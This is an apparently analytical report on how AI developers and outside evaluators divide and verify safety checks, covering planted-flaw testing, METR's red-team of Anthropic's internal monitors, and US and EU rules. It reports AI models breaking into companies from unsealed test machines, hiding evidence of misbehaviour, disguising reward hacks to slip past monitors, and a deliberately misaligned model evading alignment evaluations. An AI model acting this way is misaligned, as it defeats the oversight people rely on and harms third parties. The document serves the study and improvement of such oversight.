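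The Grenfell Tower fire in London is a well-documented recent example of unclear responsibility for an assembled system. A refurbishment had covered the tower block with combustible panels and insulation, and 72 people died when it burned in June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the architect, Studio E, the main contractor, Rydon, and the cladding subcontractor, Harley, either had not properly understood their duties or had paid little attention to them. It also found that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for making sure they were safe. The local authority's building control department should have caught the problem but did not.

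The evidence about the parts was also poor. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had marketed it for tall buildings based on a fire test of a different wall with cement-based outer panels. It had not disclosed that the test wall contained extra fire-resistant boards. Even an honest test of that wall would have been weak evidence about the one at Grenfell, where the same insulation sat behind panels with a highly combustible plastic core.

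The comparison with AI evaluations has limits. Grenfell also involved dishonesty by manufacturers and years of weak regulation, which a table would not have fixed. The companies' contracts also gave them duties, so naming an owner in a document isn't enough. The owner has to read the entry and accept it. A contractor and developer could arrange this by going through the register together before each evaluation and having every owner sign.

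The last row of the illustrative register assigns the whole evaluation to the developer's head of evaluations. The developer is a sensible choice because it can withhold the model until every check is done, and it usually has the most to lose. The head of evaluations would collect what each owner assumes about the others' work, pass on every change to the people it affects, and run the combined trial, but wouldn't repeat the other checks. Because the developer also wants the evaluation to start on time, an outside firm should repeat the trial if the possible harm justifies the cost.

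Someone in this position at Grenfell might have noticed an unfinished check. Exova, the fire engineering consultancy, wrote in a 2013 version of its fire safety strategy that the refurbishment would not worsen the spread of fire over the outside of the building, and that a later version would confirm this. Exova never produced that version, and the work went ahead without it. A register would have listed the confirmation with an owner, a due date and no evidence, and the person responsible for the whole would have had to refuse to start the work.

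## Testing whether the assigned checks were done and would catch a flaw

Even if every owner signs the responsibility register, that doesn't prove that anyone did the checks, or that the checks could have found a flaw. For example, a caretaker may truthfully record that he pressed a smoke alarm's test button every month, but the button mainly tests the battery and the horn. Someone has to expose the alarm to smoke to find out whether it detects smoke.

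### Was the check done?

The easiest evidence to collect is the kind of log specified in the register, provided that the check itself records each command and its full output as it runs. Faking such a log, for example by inventing 40 failed connection attempts with plausible timings, would take deliberate fraud. The log should be stored where neither the owner nor the AI agent under test can edit it. METR's *Updates* warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore protect their recording tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

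A log full of failed connections can also come from a broken test. If the script contains a misspelt address, every attempt will fail, whether or not the machine is sealed. To rule this out, the owner can run the same script on a machine known to have internet access, where it should succeed, and keep both logs.

A check can cover nearly all activity and still miss the part that matters most. Charnock and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's figure, less than 0.1% of agent activity fell outside its monitoring. But its monitors of written reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. A log should therefore list what the check skipped as well as what it covered.

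The party assigned the checks also produces the logs, so someone else should repeat a few of the checks. That person should choose which ones, preferably at random and after the owner has finished, because an owner who knows the selection in advance can do those checks carefully and neglect the rest. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear and food-hygiene inspectors make unannounced visits for a similar reason. They add that surprise visits would be awkward at an AI developer, which may need time to arrange security and might have to pause a large training run.

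Repeating a test on an AI model seldom gives an identical result, because the same input can produce different outputs. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* stresses this difficulty. The developer and the evaluator therefore have to compare rates. For example, a developer might report that 5% of attacks on its safeguards succeed, and an evaluator who repeats 100 of them might succeed nine times. If the true rate is 5%, chance alone would produce nine or more successes about 6% of the time. The evaluator would have good reason to run another few hundred attacks, but not to accuse the developer of wrongdoing.

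### How many checks to repeat

If an evaluator repeats 60 randomly chosen checks and finds no fault, it can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate among all the checks is below about 5%. If the true fault rate is p, the chance that all 60 turn out fine is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 4.6% when p is 5%.

If an evaluator repeats n checks and finds no faults, the fault rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 repeats without a fault, and getting it down to 0.1% takes 3,000. A single fault in 60 repeats raises the limit from 5% to nearly 8%. The evaluator can also investigate what caused the fault, since the same cause may affect other checks.

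Checking a random sample works well for common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. In the 2026 test-environment breaches, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. If a reviewer had read a random 1% of those transcripts, each of the six would have had a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance of including at least one would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%.

| Share of transcripts read | Number read | Chance of including any of the six | Bad runs that could exist if the sample is clean (95% confidence) |
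|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | 298 |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% | 58 |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 28 |
| 39% | 54,992 | 95% | 6 |

There could have been nearly 300 break-ins even if a 1% sample contained none. The table also assumes that the reviewer would recognise a break-in on reading one, which is optimistic when the transcripts are full of permitted attacks.

Testing the network connection before the run would have been far more effective, because the open connection was probably much more common than the break-ins it allowed. One working test would have been enough to detect an open connection in any environment that had one. If only one environment in 20 had been open, testing 60 at random would have found at least one open environment 95% of the time. When a rare harm has a common cause that someone can test directly, testing repeatedly for the cause is nearly always a better use of time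 than sampling for the harm.

Sampling also depends on a complete list to sample from. Anthropic's July review missed the fourth incident because the transcripts of that incident were not in the set it searched, so reading more of that set would not have helped.

Developers can now have AI models read every transcript, so they no longer have to rely on a sample. The models might still miss a flaw in a transcript they read.

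### Planting flaws

The most direct way to test whether a check would catch a flaw is to plant flaws and count how many the checker finds. Software engineers have done this since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. An AI developer could insert altered transcripts into a reviewer's ordinary workload, or have a contractor open a harmless connection that the monitor should report. The reviewer shouldn't know which items are planted, and someone has to keep a list of the planted flaws so that they can all be removed afterward.

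Suppose a checker finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, a detection rate of 75%. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 51% to 91%, so the checker may miss nearly half of all flaws or fewer than one in ten. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points on either side would take around 70 planted flaws.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of the number of real flaws. If the same checker found 30 real flaws, and these were as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 40 in total. Using the ends of the interval instead of 75% gives a range of 33 to 59.

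Such tests can reveal that a check hardly works even though everyone carries it out. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports were screening passengers, and their logs would have recorded this.

Planted flaws are useful only if they resemble real ones. People tend to plant flaws they can easily imagine, which are also the flaws a checker is likely to look for. Past incidents are a better source. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to several of its safeguards and found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But three incidents are a small sample, and a filter that blocks only 37% of such attacks would still block all three about one time in 20.

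Anthropic accidentally ran a test of the same kind when its scan of 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again, which suggests that the scan worked. But four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, and staff who already knew about the incidents could have designed a scan that was especially good at finding them. The result makes it unlikely that dozens of similar break-ins remain undetected in those transcripts, but one or two might.

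Detection rates also depend on whether the model disguises the flaw. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. The monitors reliably caught about 90%. Anthropic then had the model repeatedly rewrite detected hacks while it could see the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of them fell below the level that counts as serious. Anthropic considers those conditions unrealistically hard, which seems right for now, since a model in training doesn't normally see that reasoning. But the 90% figure applies to undisguised hacks, so a developer can't rely on it for a deceptive model.

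A whole model can serve as the planted flaw. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model called "Hacker-Opus", which was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it. One model isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but this failure is more informative than many clean results on models when nobody knows whether they are misaligned.

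### Estimating the flaws that both parties missed

If the developer and the evaluator search for flaws separately, they can estimate the number of remaining flaws without planting any. Biologists developed the method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Say the developer finds 30 flaws and the evaluator finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The evaluator found 12 of the developer's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws there are, its 20 flaws are 40% of the total, so the total is 50:

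30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50

The two parties found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different flaws between them, so an estimated 12 are still unfound. A rough 95% interval for the total number of flaws is 38 to about 61.

The estimate assumes that the evaluator is as good at finding flaws the developer missed as flaws the developer found. The evaluator is usually worse at finding the missed ones, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are another 30 flaws that appear only when a model doesn't detect that it is being tested, and neither party can find them. The two lists of flaws would be the same, so the estimate would still be 50 when the true number is 80.

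Even a mild tendency to miss the same flaws makes capture–recapture badly underestimate how many remain. If two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance formula gives 37 flaws that both miss. Each checker finds 900 flaws and 837 are found by both, so capture–recapture estimates a total of 968. That estimate is only 3% too low, but the checkers have already found 963 flaws between them, so they would conclude that about five remain when there are 37.

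The estimate of unfound flaws can also come out far too high if the parties divide the work or the developer tells the evaluator which flaws to skip, because their lists will then hardly overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to tell outside attackers about known weaknesses saves effort, but it makes this method useless. A developer could withhold its list for the first few days to get a usable estimate, then share it to save some effort. Someone also has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw, and a few wrong matches would change the result noticeably.

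Software engineers have tried the method on inspections, in which several people read the same document or program and list its defects. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues compared its estimates with the known number of defects in real inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. They recommended using at least four inspectors and a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In 2004, Håkan Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of research and found that most studies favoured the same version, but that there was little experience of using it in practice.

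Most AI evaluations have only one or two outside parties. Khaled El Emam and Oliver Laitenberger simulated inspections with two inspectors in 2001 and found that a version of the estimate that allows for inspectors of different ability still led to better decisions about whether to re-inspect than never re-inspecting. Two parties can therefore use the estimate as a reason to keep looking. If it suggests that 12 flaws remain, there are probably at least that many, but an estimate of zero is weak evidence for stopping.

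### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026, David Rein, a METR staff member, spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict AI agents inside the company by trying to defeat them (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to the systems and made employees available to answer questions.

Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Some agent activity escaped monitoring, and he could reliably fool some of the monitors. Anthropic fixed one weakness within a day and others later. METR concluded that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Rein judged that roughly 5 to 20 basic weaknesses remained that agents could exploit if they knew about them.

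He thought the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but that it was much less likely to catch any particular one. For example, if each attack had a 20% chance of being caught, a model that tried ten times would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once. But a single successful attack might cause harm, or switch off the monitoring before the next attempt.

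Rein's tests also suggested that the models of the time couldn't plan such attacks well. He collected 32 ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked models to identify the good ones. The best model got 59% right, a score that guessing would match about one time in five. A human researcher got about 90% right on 12 of the questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used the exercise as one source for a broader judgement about "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

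The exercise is strong evidence that Anthropic's monitoring had gaps its own staff had missed, but weaker evidence of how many. Rein chose attacks he expected to work, so his success rate can't be used to estimate how often the monitoring would catch ordinary misbehaviour. His figure of 5 to 20 is an expert's guess, and because he worked alone, there was no second list to check it against. Two testers keeping separate lists for the first week could have produced a capture–recapture estimate with little extra work.

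It also covered only part of the process. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's account doesn't mention a test of what happens after a monitor raises an alarm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises the alarms and people review them. An attack that the monitor correctly flags could still be missed if a later filter discards the warning.

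Anthropic received a 26-page report, some METR staff saw a redacted version, and the public got extracts in May. Withholding working instructions for defeating a live security system is sensible, but it prevents readers from judging for themselves how severe the weaknesses are.

METR has since run a similar test at another company, OpenAI. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR reported on 22 October 2026 that they had also found several new vulnerabilities.

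### When a finished check lapses

Rein wrote that much of his confidence in Anthropic's monitoring relied on "security by obscurity". The agents of March 2026 mostly didn't know how the monitoring worked. If a later model learns this, for example from being trained on the relevant code, the conclusion no longer holds, even if the monitors haven't changed. Anthropic has released several more capable models since then, so the exercise is now better evidence of what kinds of weakness to look for than of how safe the current arrangement is.

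The table suggests which changes should end a check's validity and how an owner could renew it cheaply.

| Finished check | Lapses when | Cheapest renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Test machines have no internet access | Anyone changes the network, the machines or the list of permitted addresses | Run the script again |
| A monitor catches a known share of planted flaws | The developer changes the monitor, its filters or the model it watches | Replay the same flaws and add some new ones |
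| A model lacks a dangerous skill | The model gets more training, new tools or more computing power per task | Repeat the tasks it came closest to solving |
| Human reviewers catch a known share of flaws | Staff change, the workload grows or a new kind of flaw appears | Plant a few flaws in routine work |

Findings that a model is dangerous usually stay valid longer than findings that it is safe. Better tools may let a model break into a hardened server that it can't break into today, but they won't take away an ability it already has. A developer short of time should therefore first repeat the tests that found the model safe.

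Small changes can be as damaging as new models. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic occasionally updates its monitoring filters without measuring how the update affects the share of problems the filters catch. Replaying a stored set of planted flaws after each update would show the effect, and the developer could automate the replay.

Deciding whether a relevant change has happened is harder for an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on events that trigger a new review, such as a large gain in capability, wider permissions for agents or a serious incident. But often only the developer can see these events. For changes to settings, the parties can use a digital fingerprint instead of relying on the developer's judgement. A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if anything in the file does.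 If the current fingerprint differs from the one in the log, the check no longer counts until someone shows that the change doesn't matter.

Some changes leave no trace in a settings file, so a check needs an expiry date too. If there is a 2% chance each week that something unnoticed makes a result wrong, the chance grows to 23% after three months. That is probably too long to wait for a property that could cause serious harm, and a monthly check would keep the chance around 8%. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have evaluators present continuously, because fixed dates leave gaps and give the developer time to prepare. Their argument is convincing for monitoring systems that change every week, but a daily presence would seem to add little for slow-changing matters such as who may approve a release.

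### Who checks the evaluators

Evaluators also make mistakes. The most serious example involves Irregular's machines, but METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally left exposed. METR investigated with outside security consultants and believes no sensitive information leaked. It deserves credit for publishing this, but readers still have to rely mainly on an evaluator's own account to judge whether it can keep a developer's secrets.

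Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The non-profit could withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose a programme to accredit auditors by level and specialism, and independent studies of audit quality paid for by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. Several of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that the non-profit might inspect. They may be unusually willing to accept scrutiny, but established evaluators could also benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet.

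Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which evaluators are competent. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argued that an evaluator paid by its client will always look biased, so a body above it has to confirm its independence. Both sell assurance or compliance services, but the problem they describe is real, because a buyer who could judge an evaluation's quality alone would have little need to hire an evaluator.

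Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, so its record is long enough to study. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, mostly by examining a selection of their audits. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

Some of the best evidence that inspection helps comes from countries that refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Those whom the PCAOB could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients whose profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections became possible. This is fairly persuasive,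 although a nervous auditor might issue more warnings without being more accurate. In 2017, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox partly addressed that doubt. They found that after inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm's fees rose and it became more likely to give an adverse opinion to clients whose accounts contained errors.

Inspection has not made auditing reliable, however. The PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They deliberately pick many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still high after two decades of inspections. Inspectors can also lose their independence. Former PCAOB employees who had joined the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff revised their files for those audits. KPMG paid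 a $50 million penalty in 2019.

An AI version would face further difficulties. Fathom points out that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books against shared standards, whereas AI systems keep changing and evaluators often have to work out with each client what counts as safe. Without a settled standard, inspectors tend to check paperwork, because they can at least agree on whether a document exists. Evaluators inspected this way would put their effort into improving their paperwork.

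People who could do the inspecting are also scarce. After the 2002 law, hundreds of small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies. DeFond and Lennox found in an earlier study that the firms that left had generally done poorer work, so investors may have lost little. AI evaluation has only a handful of specialist organisations, and losing one could leave a subject such as dangerous biology with almost no outside testing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a related concern in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* in October 2026. He welcomed Anthropic's decision to give METR this employee-level access but argued that six people can't audit a leading AI developer, and that the areas they don't reach will go unreviewed. If an oversight body recruited two of the six, even more would go unreviewed.

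These objections are mostly reasons to start small and to test evaluators' results instead of their files. US rules for medical laboratories offer a model. They require laboratories to analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows, typically five at a time, three times a year. Staff must treat these samples like patients' samples and may not compare answers with other laboratories. For most tests, laboratories must get at least 80% right.

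An overseer could similarly send every AI evaluator the same transcripts with planted flaws, or a model with a hidden fault, and publish the scores. This would take a few specialists rather than a large inspectorate, and could start before anyone agreed on a full set of standards. The scores would be a coarse measure at first, since an evaluator that got all 15 samples right in a year would show only that its error rate was probably below 18%. The overseer would also have to keep inventing new flaws, because evaluators that learned its habits could score well without getting better at finding real flaws.

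## What laws and company commitments require of each side

A responsibility register binds only the parties that agree to it. The AI safety laws passed so far apply to developers whether or not they agree, but mostly require them to publish a safety plan and follow it. The developer decides much of what the plan contains, including how much testing outsiders do.

Developers can follow the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Illinois, California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table shows what each of these requires and who is accountable if both sides miss a flaw.

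| Instrument | Developer must check | Outsider must check | May one rely on the other? | Who answers for a shared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious large-scale risks, before and after release | The same risks before release, with two exceptions | Partly; outside tests come on top of the developer's own | Developer, to the European Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Catastrophic risks, under its own published plan | Whether the developer complied with the plan and the law's other safety duties | The auditor may use the developer's records | Developer, if it broke its plan or another duty |
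| California SB 53 (law) | Catastrophic risks, under its own published plan | Nothing | No specific rule | Developer, if it broke its plan or another duty |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (laws; criteria due by 2028) | Nothing new | Nothing, unless someone hires an auditor | Depends on future criteria | Nobody under SB 813, though a court may consider an audit |
| New York RAISE Act (law; effective 2027) | Catastrophic risks, under its own published plan | Probably nothing | No specific rule | Developer, if it broke its plan or another duty |
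| White House accord (voluntary) | Its internal controls | An outside auditor has a role, but no law defines it | No legal rule | Nobody in court |

The state laws penalise developers for particular failures, such as withholding a document or breaking their own plan. If a developer follows its plan and an auditor correctly confirms this, both can still miss a dangerous flaw without breaking the law. Anyone harmed would then have to sue under ordinary law.

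### Europe's duty to use outside testers

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code, has the table's strongest requirement for outside testing. Its drafters assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, a developer can also comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

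With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 requires a developer that signs the Code to have qualified independent evaluators test its model "in addition to internal model evaluations," so neither side's tests can replace the other's.

A developer may skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way. A new flagship model would seldom qualify, because developers build it to score higher. The exception suits smaller models and minor updates. But a model that skipped outside testing could apparently serve as the comparison for the next one, so small differences might add up from one model to the next.

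A developer may also go without outside tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the lack of outside tests in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. Because there are so few specialists in subjects such as dangerous biology, a developer acting in good faith could easily fail to find an evaluator.

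The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, not as a strict minimum. The 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, so an evaluator with tests ready may need less. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and Irregular typically has two or three. A developer should have to explain a difference that large.

Under the Code, developers needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and they may accept an evaluator's assurance that it has enough staff. They must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that it can interpret the results independently. If 5% of the outputs were faulty, five samples would include at least one faulty output only about 23% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when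 a result is close to a threshold.

The Code leaves responsibility with the developer and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, places no direct duties on outside assurance providers. It requires developers to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. These assignments make it harder for executives to blame each other, but they wouldn't settle whether a developer or its contractor must test a network connection.

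### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

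The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

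The auditor judges whether the developer has complied. For example, if the developer has promised in its framework to run a hacking test before every release, the auditor would confirm that the tests took place and that the right people reviewed the results. It would also have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but it wouldn't have to repeat the tests or decide whether they were difficult enough.

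Auditors get strong access rights, including to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it harder to defend an unwelcome conclusion later.

The Act doesn't specify how much an auditor may rely on the developer's own checks. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which in finance would require the auditor to test some of that work before relying on it. The auditor's report must describe its method and the nature of the information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell what the auditor accepted without checking. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

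The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Payment can't depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The ban on financial interests doesn't mention competitors, so a firm partly owned by one developer could apparently audit another, though it would have to disclose how it manages conflicts of interest.

A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a misleading statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Careless auditors don't face these penalties. Only the state attorney general can bring a case under the Act. Victims get no new right to sue but keep their existing rights.

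The Act would probably not have required developers to report the break-ins from Irregular's test machines, even if it had been in force. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage seems to have been far below the catastrophic threshold. The EU Code requires a developer to send an initial report within five days of learning that its model's involvement led to a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. The Opus 4.7 case, at least, would probably qualify, though regulators could dispute whether a small database breach is serious enough.

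### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the duties such laws share, including risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted in July that California had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

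California passed two laws on AI auditing in September, and neither appears to change developers' obligations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 tells a state agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly doesn't require any developer to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country.

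SB 813 could still improve the checks that developers choose to buy. The agency must have a procedure for suspending or removing designated organizations, and must consider reasons such as conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. A designated organization that left its test machines connected to the internet could therefore lose its status, but the procedure would not apply to a contractor that never applied for designation.

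Sources differ on whether New York's law requires an independent audit. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reports that it required a single audit, when a developer first became large enough to be covered. Cooley, a law firm, describes independent verification as a significant new requirement in Illinois, which suggests that New York's amended law has no such audit. Cooley's account is more likely to be right, since the law went through several versions and a reporter could easily have described an earlier one.

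The White House accord goes further, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignored it might lose the administration's goodwill, which could matter much more to some companies than to others.

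### What "as appropriate" leaves open

Developers also promise outside evaluation in their own frameworks, but with qualifications. Charnock and colleagues quote three of these frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for capability and alignment evaluations by the company "and by external parties as appropriate". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes external evaluations "as appropriate". In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on independent evaluations "when available and feasible".

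OpenAI's wording is a little stricter in principle. A developer can decide that an outside test isn't appropriate because it trusts its own results, whereas "available and feasible" suggests that OpenAI should arrange one unless something prevents it. In practice, the developer controls much of what makes a test feasible, including when the model is ready, how long evaluators have and what access they get. If a developer finishes its safeguards two days before release, its own schedule makes a thorough outside test infeasible.

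Some flexibility is reasonable, because an outside test of a minor update may waste time that a small evaluator needs for a more dangerous model, and a rigid promise could force a developer to hire an incompetent evaluator. But a developer could stay flexible and still be accountable if it stated in advance which results trigger an outside test, how much time the evaluator gets, and who approves an exception. A promise like "an outside team gets ten working days with any model that crosses our cyber threshold" would be easy to check.

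The state laws may discourage such precision, because Illinois penalises a developer for breaking its own framework and a vague promise is much harder to break. An auditor could show that an evaluator got six days instead of ten, but would struggle to show that a developer was wrong to consider a test inappropriate. A developer that has already made a precise promise can't weaken it without disclosing the change, though, because it must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.

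In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a stricter arrangement for risk reports, in which a developer makes its case for how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are adequate. Lawmakers would require developers to have independent evaluators review these reports. Under the terms reproduced in the California committee's analysis, the evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish its own review, including whether the redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. The developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

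This would go further than the Illinois audit because the evaluator would judge the developer's conclusion about risk as well as whether the developer followed its plan. METR has already reviewed some of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. But the June text is a proposal for legislation, and the "as appropriate" wording in Anthropic's own policy commits the company to much less.

### Reviews of whether a company kept its promises

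A developer can have someone check whether it follows its safety framework even if no law requires it. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent organisation do this, and sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions. The paper predicts that such reviews will make companies more likely to comply and will reassure both their boards and outsiders. Its list of drawbacks includes risks to confidential information, the expense, and damage to the company's reputation. It argues that practices from other industries can reduce these drawbacks but not remove them.

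Compliance reviews may discourage staff under pressure to release a model from skipping steps, which is probably the reviews' most important benefit. They should also be easier to do consistently than risk reviews, because two reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a test happened than on whether a model is dangerous.

A company can comply fully with an inadequate safety framework. If Anthropic's framework had not mentioned isolating contractors' machines, a compliance reviewer could have approved everything while those machines were online. A developer with a limited budget may do better to pay for one more test of a dangerous property than for a comprehensive compliance review. A minimal review still seems worthwhile for most large developers, especially if the reviewer also lists important properties that the framework omits.

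Reviews are partly meant to put a company's reputation at risk, since a company with no violations has little to fear from publication. But a company might respond to an embarrassing finding by weakening its framework. A reviewer could make this less tempting by clearly distinguishing missed deadlines from skipped safeguards.

### Who pays for the damage

Contracts can decide how a developer and an evaluator share a loss. A contract might include an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover the other's losses, usually up to a limit. Suppose an evaluator leaves a test machine connected to the internet, the developer's model breaks into a company, and a court orders the developer to pay $2 million. If the evaluator has promised to cover such losses only up to $300,000, the developer still pays $1.7 million, even though the evaluator could have prevented the break-in most easily.

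A higher limit would give the contractor a stronger reason to check the connection, but a small evaluator might not be able to pay or get insurance. Whatever the limit, attaching the responsibility register to the contract would give the parties less to argue about when something went wrong. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published their terms.

Contracts should also cover who must be told about an incident. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to ask whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that begin in a vendor's environment and reach their own. Such terms would help a developer's customers, but the companies that Claude broke into may have had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular to rely on.

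Victims could still sue for negligence. In the United States, they would generally have to show that the developer or contractor owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make exceptions, such as for unusually dangerous work, which might include running a model with its safeguards off. Victims could also argue that the developer itself was careless because it never tested the connection. No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to AI evaluations.

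It is also unclear whether an evaluator would be liable for wrongly reporting that a model was safe. Courts have ruled differently in older cases about other kinds of checkers. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had endorsed them. A court might therefore be more willing to hold an evaluator liable for physical injuries than for purely financial losses.

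### Whether an audit could protect a developer in court

According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers partial protection from liability (a "safe harbour") if an approved organisation had certified their models. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care. The victim could have overcome this presumption only with evidence that the developer had been careless.

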